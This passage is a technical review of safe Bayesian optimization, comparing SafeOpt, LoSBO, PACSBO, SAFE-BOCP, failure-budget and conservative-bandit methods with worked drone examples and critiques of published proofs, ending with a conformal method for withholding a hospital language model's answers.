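It scores 1.19 at the seed gain of 1.0, where the original drone scores 1.15, so one noisy flight isn't enough to tell them apart. But this drone is unsafe at every gain above 1.25. Its norm is 3.59 and its steepest slope is 5.07, both above the engineer's assumed bounds of B = 2 and L = 3. After a first flight that scores 1.2, SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2 certifies the gains from 0.7 to 1.3, as before. It next flies at either 0.7 or 1.3, and the score at 1.3 is −0.25.

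Using the proved multiplier for B = 2 only delays the mistake. After the first flight, the safe set ends at a gain of 1.2, but SafeOpt adds a gain of 1.3 as soon as the lower limit on the score at a gain of 0.9 reaches 1.2. The true score at 0.9 is 1.58, so this takes only a few more flights near that gain.

### Why B is hard to know

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed many formulas for the RKHS norm, looking for one that an engineer could use. Some show what makes the norm large, but they don't give a way to calculate it from quantities such as a drone's mass and motor limits. Others use the function's values at a finite list of settings, but they need exact values and in general yield only lower bounds on the norm.

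For the drone with the steep drop, exact scores at gains of 1.0 and 1.1 would prove that the norm of f is at least 3.33, so B = 2 is too low. For the original drone, the same two flights would prove only that the norm is at least 1.40, when it is 1.71. Data can show that B is too low but never that it is high enough, because f could have another bump at gains nobody has flown.

Noise makes even the first kind of discovery slow. The steep drone loses 0.45 between gains of 1.0 and 1.1, where L = 3 allows a loss of 0.30. With one flight at each gain, the excess of 0.15 is about one standard deviation of the noise in the difference.

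Estimating B during the run is also circular, because the engineer needs B to decide which gains are safe to fly and needs flights at many gains to estimate B. Fiedler and colleagues make the same point about estimating L. A separate tuning phase doesn't help, because its flights would have to be safe too.

B also has to cover the unsafe settings, where functions tend to vary most sharply. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues give a simple example in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025). The setting is a number a that multiplies a system's error at every time step. After 1,000 steps, the error is 0.004% of its initial value if a = 0.99 and 21,000 times its initial value if a = 1.01. A function with such a jump has an enormous norm, even if it is smooth wherever the system is stable.

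Choosing a very large B to be safe can leave the search stuck at the seed set. It is also unclear what counts as very large, because nobody has an intuition for the size of the norm. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) call it "at present impossible" to bound the norm reliably from established engineering knowledge.

### A kernel that is too smooth

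The same function has a different norm under every kernel. For the original drone's score, and with the gain as a continuous variable, the length γ of the squared-exponential kernel has this effect:

| Kernel length γ | Norm of the drone's score |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 1.71 |
| 1.3 | 2.12 |
| 1.4 | 3.41 |
| 1.5 | infinite |

The norm bound B = 2 is correct if the engineer assumes a kernel length of γ = 1, but not if she assumes 1.3. Over a continuous range of gains, no B is large enough once the assumed length reaches √2, because the score consists of bumps of length 1 and a kernel that long can't reproduce them with a finite norm. With only 26 gains the norm is finite, but it may be far above 2. Assuming too short a length does less harm to the guarantee, but each flight then gives the model less information about neighbouring gains.

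Fiedler and colleagues tested this mistake with a proved multiplier and the usual δ of 1%. They generated functions with a Matérn kernel and gave the algorithm a length four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since an average can't exceed the worst case, but either one implies that at least one function had violations in more than 9% of its runs. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length made little difference to performance.

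A review by Stenger and colleagues cites a 2019 case in which Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann used a safe optimizer on an autonomous racing car. After every lap, the optimizer adjusted the tyre grip value used by the car's planner, subject to limits on wheel slip and on the distance from the planned line. They reported safety violations and traced them to wrong parameters in the Gaussian process. Their tests included simulations and a full-size car, but the review does not specify which tests produced the violations.

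Ordinary Bayesian optimizers refit the kernel's length scale as data arrive. This is risky in a safe run because all the data come from the safe set, where the function may be much smoother than outside it. Stenger and colleagues list many safe applications that keep the parameters fixed, usually with a Matérn kernel and short length scales. They add that it is not always clear how to choose these values when the function is unknown.

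Other methods start with a smooth kernel and move to shorter length scales and larger norms during the run, so that the assumptions eventually hold for the true function. Margraf and colleagues describe one such schedule as independent of the data and prone to too much exploration. These methods aim for good average performance, which only requires the assumptions to become true at some point, whereas safety requires them to be true before the second experiment.

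### Two, three or four standard deviations

The first proved multiplier was far too large to use, and all the later ones require B. Programmers therefore replaced the formula with a constant. The quadrotor flights used 2, and Fiedler and colleagues report that β was set to 3 in the tuning of a pendulum and to 4 in a later method for dynamical systems. According to Stenger and colleagues, a constant was still the usual choice in practice in 2026.

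Fiedler and colleagues tested how often a band with β = 2 fails to contain the whole function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set. The band failed in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

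That standard deviation is 87% of the largest possible for an average of 2,727. The maximum, 4,453, would occur if every function had failed either always or never. So β = 2 works nearly always for many functions and hardly ever for some others, rather than failing about 27% of the time for each one, and a user doesn't know which kind of function she has.

The set-up may have contributed to this. The paper describes taking measurements at inputs between 0 and 1 but checking the band at inputs from −2 to 2. If that is accurate, most of the checked range had no data nearby. The band there covered values from −2 to 2, so a function that exceeded 2 in that region would have failed the check with every data set.

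A wrong band need not lead to an unsafe experiment, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2. On the worst of 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit within 20 experiments. The average over all 100 was 3.95%. They gave SafeOpt a correct Lipschitz constant, computed from the function itself and then raised by 10%, so the violations came from the band alone.

### Real-β-SafeOpt

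Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, puts the determinant formula for β_t back into the algorithm. With the correct norm, it had no violations on the function where β = 2 had failed 2,862 times.

But the formula needs B, and the 1,338 failed runs mentioned earlier, which used B = 2.5, were on this same function. Real-β-SafeOpt restores the theorem's guarantee, but the user still has to find B.

### LoSBO: a slope and a noise bound

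The second remedy removes B from the safety rule altogether. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After an experiment at x_t with the measured outcome y_t, it certifies a setting x' if

y_t − E − L·d(x_t, x') ≥ h.

The proof takes one line:

f(x') ≥ f(x_t) − L·d(x_t, x') ≥ y_t − E − L·d(x_t, x') ≥ h.

Every certified setting is safe, and so is the whole run. As with the other certain bands, there is no δ.

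LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose among certified settings. If the kernel is wrong, the search may be inefficient, but it stays safe. The engineer can therefore change β, refit the kernel length after every flight or use a model that doesn't fit the drone at all. In SafeOpt, any of these could invalidate the safety guarantee.

The rule uses each measured outcome separately instead of averaging them. Repeating a flight can still help, because the highest score counts. If the noise is close to +E in one of ten flights, that flight yields nearly the same certificate as an exact measurement.

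LoSBO's proof also works with a weaker assumption than the one Fiedler and colleagues state. If the score is continuous, L only has to be right where the score is above the threshold h, however it behaves below. Suppose x' is unsafe. Somewhere between x_t and x', the score must first drop to h, and all settings up to that point are safe. If L limits the slope on this safe stretch, the drop uses up the margin, and the rule won't certify anything beyond it. The assumption about B can't be weakened in this way, because the norm depends on the whole function.

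When a low reading would trigger an emergency stop, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the noise limit, so that measured outcomes at newly certified settings can't fall below h either. They used this doubled margin when they compared LoSBO with the other versions, again on 100 functions with 10,000 runs each:

| Safety rule | Stuck at the seed set | Runs with a violation | Worst function | Final result |
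|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Real-β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Real-β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Real-β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The last column shows how far the recommended setting had moved from the threshold towards the optimum. LoSBO did best, even though Real-β-SafeOpt used the true norm, because LoSBO could explore with β = 2 without compromising safety.

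LoSBO's clean record does not show that L is easy to get right. LoSBO received a correct slope and a correct noise limit in every run, so a violation would have meant an error in the program. With L = 3 on the steep drone and E = 0.2, LoSBO certifies the unsafe gain of 1.3 after a first score of 1.2, just as SafeOpt did. The guarantee has no δ to allow for such failures, which can occur in most runs.

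Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) point out in *PACSBO* that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating the constant is itself delicate. Fiedler and colleagues reply that an engineer can at least interpret the constant as a slope, which limits how much the score can change when she turns the gain by 0.1. She may be able to derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. Stenger and colleagues recommend much the same approach but warn that it is not trivial.

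The reply is partly persuasive, because an engineer can judge whether L = 3 is plausible for a drone but can hardly do the same for B = 2. If she gets the slope from a simulation, though, it is the slope of the simulated drone, so she would still need a margin for what the simulation leaves out.

LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of coming close to the best reachable setting, because the original proof relies on the safety rule and the model working together. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, although they have not come across one.

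### Is a constant so bad?

Constant multipliers have worked well on hardware. SafeOpt and its variants have been applied to systems including quadrotors, rotating drives, a pendulum and a legged robot, mostly with a constant multiplier. Stenger and colleagues accept that the theorem often doesn't apply when the multiplier is constant, but they say that the result may still be useful "cautious" behaviour. A defender of constants can add that, even with the correct B, the multiplier from the proof often prevents any search.

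Fiedler and colleagues answer that this changes the problem. If a team finds a suitable β by trial and error, the trials are part of the experiment, and their crashes count. If it picks β from experience with other machines, it is doing cautious optimization, which may be sensible but has no probabilistic safety guarantee.

The hardware record is also weak evidence, because a small number of clean runs can't rule out a substantial failure rate. If a few machines behave like the worst function and the rest are harmless, most teams will report success regardless of what happens on those few machines.

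An engineer who can only guess is probably still better off guessing B than β. In the simulations, B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, led to about a fifth as many violations as β = 2 and the same final result. The proved formula widens the band as the run goes on and allows for the noise, while a constant β does neither. The difference may not matter for a drone that is cheap to repair, but neither guess guarantees safety for a patient or a unique machine.

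### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO ("probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization") tries to estimate the function's norm instead of guessing it. The norm of the Gaussian process's mean approaches the true norm from below, so using it directly risks an underestimate, which is dangerous. PACSBO therefore trains a neural network on artificial functions whose norms are known. The network predicts the true norm from the norm of the mean and from how densely the run has sampled the settings.

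A second step checks the prediction. The computer generates many random functions that agree with the measurements, apart from noise, and averages their norms. It accepts the prediction if the predicted value is at least this average plus a margin for sampling error. Otherwise it generates more functions and checks again. If the prediction still fails when the computer reaches its limit, the computer multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

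Under the theorem, an accepted estimate is at least the true norm with probability 1 − δ if the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as f. But that assumption is most of what the engineer wanted to know. The probability covers only the error from averaging a finite number of random functions.

With few measurements, the average depends mainly on two numbers that the user chooses, the number of kernel bumps in each random function and the range of their weights. The published examples use 100 bumps with weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, which typically gives a norm of √(100/3), or about 5.8, whatever f is. For a function with a true norm of 1, PACSBO required an estimate of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The data eventually outweigh the user's choices, but safety depends most on B at the beginning of a run.

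Tokmak, Schön and Baumann also tested PACSBO with a badly chosen limit on the weights of its random functions. They set the limit to 0.04 for a function with a norm of 2, so the random functions varied much too little, and gave SafeOpt a B of 0.4. SafeOpt made unsafe choices and PACSBO did not, because the neural network still predicted a reasonable norm. This is encouraging, but the theorem no longer applied. They also tuned a real pendulum for 15 experiments without a failure, and left a proof of safety to future work.

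The 2025 follow-up paper gives such a proof. Tokmak and colleagues now assume that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, f is unlikely to have a larger norm than nearly all the random functions. With 1,000 functions, the computer can discard the largest norms, almost 80 of them, and use the next largest as B. We can still be 99% confident that B is high enough with probability at least 90%. The neural network can only raise this value.

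The safety theorem states that, with confidence 1 − κ, the probability that all experiments in a run are safe is at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ is the allowed chance that B is too low. In the reported experiments, κ and δ were each 1% and γ was 10%, so the total failure probability could be almost 12%. A smaller γ would require a higher B and slow the search.

The published algorithm contains a slip that would stop it from working. It starts with B = ∞ and never lets B fall, so B would stay infinite. The estimates in the experiments become tighter with more data, so the intended rule is presumably that B can never rise. Under that rule, one estimate that is too low keeps B too low for the rest of the run.

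In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, within the allowed 10%. On a function with a norm of 5, it stayed safe and found the optimum, while SafeOpt was too cautious with B = 25 and made unsafe choices with B = 1. The method also kept six simulated control tasks safe, including a lunar lander that SafeOpt crashed when B was too small, and it tuned a pendulum in 30 safe experiments.

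To make this work in several dimensions, the successor extends an idea from PACSBO and computes separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. Restricting a function to a smaller region never increases its norm. These local norms exclude erratic behaviour far away in the unsafe part, so the search can move faster where the function is smooth.

The remaining guarantee holds only on average. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption puts a prior on f and that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. They argue, correctly, that assuming a value for B also restricts the possible functions. But a correct B protects each individual drone, whereas under the new assumption up to 10% of drones can have norms above the estimate, and those same drones may fail in every run.

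In their 2026 paper, Tokmak and colleagues write that existing ways of bounding the norm or the Lipschitz constant from data are either heuristic or give guarantees that average over functions.

### Learning from earlier machines

An average guarantee is more convincing if the distribution comes from real machines instead of random kernel bumps. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) uses data from related tasks, such as earlier runs with the same robot under different conditions, to train neural networks that define the mean and kernel of a Gaussian process. Where there are no data, the learned model reverts to an ordinary kernel.

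That fallback kernel matters for safety, so Rothfuss and colleagues choose its length and variance by two measures. Calibration compares how often the confidence intervals contain the values from earlier tasks with how often they should. Sharpness measures how narrow the intervals are. Wide intervals are easy to calibrate but useless for a search, so the method looks for the sharpest model that is still calibrated. On test functions and a high-precision motion system, safe optimizers needed fewer experiments with the learned models, and the researchers report no loss of safety.

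The method assumes that the earlier functions and the new one are representative of each other, for example as independent draws from the same random process. This is nearly true for the factory with 10,000 drones of one model, so the guarantee holds on average across its drones.

Supporting a small failure probability takes many machines. As with clean runs, the factory would need 299 further drones without a wrong band to support a failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence.

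The data can also be hard to get. If the earlier runs were safe, they contain few measurements beyond the threshold, so they give little information about how steeply the score falls there. A factory can deliberately crash a few drones to find out, but a hospital can't deliberately harm patients. The first machine of a new kind has no earlier runs at all.

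## Guarantees that allow some violations

An engineer who can justify neither B nor L, and who has no data from earlier machines, can't promise a run without violations. She may still be able to promise a run with few of them. If N is the number of unsafe experiments among T, the possible guarantees run from strict to loose as follows:

| Guarantee | Requirement |
|---|---|
| No violation in the run | N = 0 |
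| Fixed failure budget | N ≤ F |
| Capped violation rate | N/T ≤ α |
| Bounded total violation | sum of max(0, h − f(x_t)) ≤ V |
| Only the final answer counts | f(final setting) ≥ h |

Each requirement can hold with certainty or with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed T, a budget of F violations and a rate cap of α are equivalent when F = αT. They differ if the engineer extends the run, because only the cap then allows more violations. A per-step guarantee limits only the average number of violations over many runs, whereas a cap applies to each run.

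The total takes severity into account. Five drone flights at a gain of 2.4, which scores −0.03, add up to 0.15, while a single flight at 3.0 adds 0.84. Wei and colleagues prove a limit on the expected total for HdSafeBO that grows roughly with √T, so the limit on the average violation per experiment shrinks as the run gets longer. For a short run, the limit is loose. With 100 drone flights, a required safety probability of 50%, δ = 5% and an information gain of 10, it is about 118, which is more than the 84 that would result from flying all 100 at the worst gain.

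### A count that sets the width

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone) introduces SAFE-BOCP, which caps the violation rate. Online conformal prediction adjusts the width of prediction intervals according to how often earlier intervals were wrong. SAFE-BOCP adjusts SafeOpt's width multiplier in the same way, so the multiplier depends on the violations so far instead of on B.

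Suppose first that the feedback on safety is exact. The algorithm keeps a running balance D, which it updates after each experiment:

D_{t+1} = D_t + η·(e_t − a).

Here e_t is 1 if experiment t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets how strongly the balance reacts, and a is the allowance per experiment:

a = ( αT − 1 − (1 − D_1)/η ) / (T − 1).

The balance D determines the multiplier β. If D is zero or less, β is zero, and the algorithm judges whether a setting is safe by the estimate alone. If D is between 0 and 1, a normal variable falls within β standard deviations of its mean with probability D, so D = 0.95 gives β = 1.96. If D is 1 or more, β is infinite, so no setting outside the seed set can pass and the algorithm may only repeat settings known to be safe.

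The drone example uses α = 5%, T = 100, η = 2 and D_1 = 0, with an extra flight at the seed gain of 1.0 before the count begins. A violation raises D by 1.93, and a safe flight lowers it by 0.07. The first multiplier is zero, and after one flight the estimate is positive at all 26 gains, so they all pass. SafeOpt's selection rule then picks the most uncertain gain, 3.0, which scores −0.84. This violation raises D to 1.93, and the next 14 flights have to use the seed gain. When the search resumes, the multiplier is 1.88.

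Safe flights make the algorithm less cautious. The engineer could start more cautiously with D_1 = 0.95, but twelve safe flights would bring the multiplier to zero anyway. The balance can also become negative, which allows more violations later. With D_1 = 0, it would be −3.54 after 50 safe flights, low enough to allow three violations in a row.

### Why the function can be anything

The proof only has to count. Suppose that the last violation happens in experiment t. The balance must then be below 1, because otherwise the algorithm would have used the seed set. Since the balance records all earlier violations,

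earlier violations < (1 − D_1)/η + a·(t − 1).

Adding the last violation and replacing t with T gives

N < 1 + (1 − D_1)/η + a·(T − 1) = αT.

The argument doesn't depend on the kernel, B or L, so the guarantee holds even if the function jumps or the Gaussian process is completely wrong. The guarantee requires a seed that is safe and stays safe, correct feedback, and a machine that still works after a violation.

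A bad model therefore makes the search slow instead of unsafe. Because the inequality is strict, the drone can have at most four violations in 100 flights, not five. If every setting outside the seed set were unsafe, the violations would come at flights 1, 16, 44 and 72, and the other 96 flights would use settings from the seed set.

The engineer has to choose T in advance. If she stops early, the number of violations still stays below αT, but the rate can be much higher than α. For example, if the first flight is unsafe and she stops there, the rate is 100%.

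The method can't reach α = 0, because without assumptions about f the only way to rule out violations is to stay in the seed set. It can't reach any α below 1/T either, because that allows less than one violation. Zhang, Park and Simeone state their theorem for every α above zero, but the proof requires a nonnegative allowance a. With T = 100 and α = 0.5%, the drone's first flight at 3.0 would break the cap. SafeOpt can target zero violations only because it assumes a kernel and a value for B.

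### Noisy feedback

With noisy feedback, an unsafe experiment can look safe. The guarantee then becomes

P( violation rate ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and SafeOpt's whole-run guarantee is the special case α = 0.

SAFE-BOCP now counts an experiment as a violation whenever the measured outcome is below the threshold plus a margin ω. It sets ω so that the noise exceeds it with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). If the noise is independent across experiments, the algorithm counts every real violation in the run with probability at least 1 − δ. For the drone, with δ = 5% and normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1, ω is 0.33.

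This margin produces false alarms, each of which uses up part of the allowance. A gain of 2.2 is safe, with a score of 0.39, but about 27% of flights at that gain would count as violations. At 2.3, which is also safe, 93% would.

Even a seed flight can cause a false alarm and be counted as a violation so, unlike in the exact case, the number of counted violations is not limited with certainty. The published proof mistakenly assumes that it is. The theorem still holds because false alarms only raise the balance, which makes the algorithm more cautious. A real violation outside the seed set is still possible only while the balance is below 1, so the counting argument works for real violations.

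The failed runs are also milder than SafeOpt's, which have no limit on the number of violations. A run fails only if the algorithm misses at least one violation, and each missed violation adds only one to the possible total. For the drone, the chance of missing two or more in a run is about 0.1%.

The user has to know how heavy the noise's upper tail is. Zhang, Park and Simeone show how to estimate it from noise samples, but this adds a further failure probability. The relevant tail is so small that, for the drone, the engineer would need nearly six million samples to keep this extra probability at 5%.

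### SAFE-BOCP against SafeOpt

Zhang, Park and Simeone first compared the two methods on artificial functions of one variable. The safety function had a norm of 1.69 under the correct kernel. The wrong kernel had a length scale three times too long.

With exact feedback, 20 experiments and the correct kernel, SafeOpt had no violations as long as B was at least the true norm. It reached about 83% of the best possible value, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP with its violation rate capped at 10%. When B was too low or the kernel was wrong, SafeOpt's violation rate rose above 10%. SAFE-BOCP's rate stayed below its cap in every case, and its result rose slightly with the wrong kernel, to about 87.5%. SafeOpt's result with the wrong kernel was higher still, but only because it violated the limit so often.

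In a longer test with the wrong kernel and a 30% cap on unsafe experiments, SAFE-BOCP reached 97.5% of the optimum by step 20. SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% by step 25, when more than 30% of its experiments had been unsafe.

They then added noise to the safety feedback and simulated 10,000 runs of 25 experiments at each noise level, with δ = 10%. For SafeOpt, they set B to ten times the true norm. With the correct kernel, both methods met their targets. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met its target only once the noise variance reached 0.1, because more noise widens its band. SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, but that target allowed two violations per run, while a single violation counted as a failure for SafeOpt.

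At high noise, SAFE-BOCP probably achieves its safety record largely by staying at the seed. With a noise variance of 0.1, the margin ω is 0.83 and the seed's true value is 0.946, so about 36% of seed measurements would count as violations. If D starts at zero, the allowance covers only about 4%, so the algorithm would almost never leave the seed after falling back to it.

Two applications gave similar results. In a simulated chemical reactor, the program tuned temperature and acidity, and a setting was unsafe if the selectivity fell below the yield. SafeOpt, with a guessed B of 3, met its target only when the noise was large, while SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level tested. The other application recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and any film that a user rated below four stars counted as unsafe. SafeOpt recommended some unsafe films even though its target was zero, while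 SAFE-BOCP kept them within every cap tested.

### Five bad films or five broken robots

With 100 experiments and α = 5%, a run with five violations keeps the promise of a capped rate. (SAFE-BOCP's own count would stop at four.)

This guarantee is sensible for film recommendations. A user who dislikes five films out of 100 has lost a few evenings, and the 95 good recommendations make up for them. The dislikes also help the program learn the user's taste. The cap's main omission is timing, since three bad films in a row may drive a user away.

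The same promise is nearly worthless if a violation destroys the robot. If experiment 7 is the first unsafe one, there is no robot left to run the other 93, so no later successes can bring the violation rate back down. With spare robots, the engineer could lose five without the promise being broken. She needs N = 0, which requires the assumptions about f that SAFE-BOCP was meant to avoid.

### Failure budgets

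The budget version suits machines with replaceable parts. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues give the example of an industrial drill (*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, 2020). A few settings might break a drill bit, but the search may find a way to drill faster. They argue that a method with zero tolerance leaves this budget unused, because it never crosses an unsafe region to reach a better safe one.

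The XsF algorithm adjusts a required probability of safety, ρ, between 1% and 99%. Each failure raises ρ, by more when few failures remain in the budget. The ratio of remaining failures to remaining experiments lowers ρ. While ρ is at most 50%, XsF may jump to unexplored regions, though it still prefers settings that the model predicts are safe. Above 50%, it tries only settings whose predicted probability of safety is at least ρ. Once the budget is used up, ρ stays at 99%.

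This makes the budget a target rather than a guarantee. Even if the model is right, 50 further experiments with a 1% risk each have about a 39% chance of at least one more failure, assuming independence. SAFE-BOCP can prevent further failures by returning to a seed that is certain to be safe. XsF doesn't require a safe seed, which helps when none is known, but it also has no point that is certain to be safe to return to at the end.

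Marco and colleagues tested XsF with a budget of 10 failures in 100 experiments. On a function with six inputs, it ran an average of 90 safe experiments, compared with 68 and 61 for two constrained optimizers that stopped when their budgets ran out. It also ended closer to the optimum. On a function with ten inputs, it averaged only 28 safe experiments. A run that completed all 100 experiments within the budget would have at least 90 safe ones, so these runs must have either ended early or exceeded the budget.

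### When a failed experiment returns no data

SAFE-BOCP only requires knowing whether an experiment was unsafe, but its Gaussian process also uses the measured value, which may be unavailable if a robot falls over. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where a failed trial returns no measurements, only the fact that it failed.

A common workaround gives each failure a fixed bad score, but someone has to choose that score. Another model records only that the safety measure was beyond the limit, not how far, and estimates the limit from the successes and failures.

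They used it on a four-legged robot that was learning to jump. Higher jumps draw more current, and too much current shuts down the motors, so the robot crashes on landing. They did not give the algorithm this current limit. The robot failed in 10 of 50 jumps, and amid these failures the algorithm found a controller that reached 0.784 metres, compared with 0.65 metres in earlier work with manual tuning. This controller, the best it found, drew about 104 amperes in total, close to the estimated limit of 112.

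The method learns to avoid crashes, but it doesn't guarantee safety or limit the number of crashes. On a test function with two inputs, 79% of its experiments were safe, while all of SafeOpt's were. But SafeOpt never left the safe region where it started, and it ended with a worse result. Ten crashes were acceptable for a light robot that could get up again, but the same search would be unacceptable for a patient.

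### Falling behind a default

Companies often care less about single bad results than about their total income. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. The conservative version adds a default option and limits how far the total reward may fall behind it:

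f(x_1) + … + f(x_t) ≥ (1 − α)·t·f_0 for every t,

where f_0 is the average reward of the default.

Here α is a fraction of reward, not of experiments. If the drone's default is the seed gain, which scores 1.15, and α is 10%, each default flight adds 0.115 to the margin between the total reward and the limit. After 17 of them, the margin is large enough for one flight at a gain of 3.0, which scores −0.84. Once the engineer has found the best gain, 1.4, each flight there adds about 0.37, and five of them allow another flight at 3.0. A conservative bandit thus keeps the total reward above the limit, but it can still allow a flight in which the drone hits something.

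*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to choices that depend on the situation, such as which customer is visiting a website. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) covers defaults whose average reward is unknown. It also adds a starting reserve, which allows the total to fall behind by a fixed amount. With a reserve of 1.9, the engineer could fly at 3.0 straight away. According to the paper, this reserve is a loss that somebody has agreed to accept, not extra statistical confidence.

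The 2026 paper constrains average rewards, so bad luck can still push the company's actual income below the required minimum. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the rewards received during the actual run, with intended applications in health care and investment.

### Comparing with a treatment nobody received

In the blood pressure trial of Avery and colleagues, a violation occurs when a patient does worse, by more than a tolerance, than they would have under standard care. But a patient who gets the new treatment doesn't get the standard one, so nobody can observe a violation directly.

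Avery and colleagues therefore combine SAFE-BOCP with a prediction. They use data from earlier patients to predict the outcome under standard care, and data from other patients to estimate how far off such predictions tend to be. This gives an upper limit that the unseen outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. If the new treatment falls short of this limit by more than the tolerance, the algorithm counts a violation. When it has used up its allowed violations, it returns to standard care, which is safe by definition here.

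Because the prediction can hide a violation, the algorithm has to aim for a lower rate:

α' = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

For α = 5% and ε = 1%, this is about 4%. With four separate predictions at 1% each, only about 1% remains.

The combination weakens SAFE-BOCP's guarantee. The cap on counted violations still applies to every run, but the number of hidden violations is random. In a trial with 100 patients and a limit of five violations, the algorithm could count four. If prediction errors were independent, two or more would occur in about 26% of trials, which could push the total over the limit. The cap also doesn't imply the theorem's other claim, that each step is safe with probability 1 − α. The drone's first counted flight was certain to be unsafe, although its run stayed within the cap.

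In tests with the reactor and the film ratings, the rate of counted violations stayed below α, and only a few of them were real. But Avery and colleagues warn that in medicine, and in most other fields where a mistake can do serious harm, a cap on how often violations happen is not enough by itself.

### Language models that can withhold an answer

A cap on the final violation rate allows a high rate early on, which some contracts forbid. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) imagine a hospital that runs its own language model to answer clinical questions. A rule-based check looks for errors such as wrong dosages, and at every moment the contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail it. The model's error rate can change because the hospital keeps retraining it. Their method is useful only if the check comes after the decision to release, since otherwise the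 hospital could withhold every answer that fails.

Withholding an answer can never add a failure, so it plays the role of the seed set. The method releases an answer if the model's confidence reaches a cut-off, which the method has to learn. It considers 15 cut-offs and runs a bet for each, like the imaginary gambler in the proof of the confidence band. Each cut-off's capital grows when an answer it would release passes the check, and shrinks when one fails. The method accepts a cut-off once its capital is large enough, and always uses the most permissive one accepted so far. It releases nothing until it has accepted one.

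The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, that the failure rate among released answers never exceeds α plus a slack term. The slack shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers released, and a further term is added if the model's reliability drifts. With δ = 5%, the main part of the slack is 22 percentage points after 100 released answers and 2.3 after 10,000, each multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the hospital stays within its 5% limit.

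The tests used the stricter limit of α itself. Khosravi and Huo replayed questions from eight collections in 480 simulated streams, and the method never exceeded the limit. Methods that control only the long-run average exceeded it in most of the settings. In five other tests, the model kept learning between rounds, and the method again stayed within the limit while releasing at least half of the answers. But most of these limits were far looser than the hospital's. On one set of medical exam questions, the limit was 20%, and 11.4% of the released answers failed.

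They also put the questions in deliberately difficult orders, for 160 streams in 16 settings. The method had no violations there either, but in nine of the 16 settings it released no answers.
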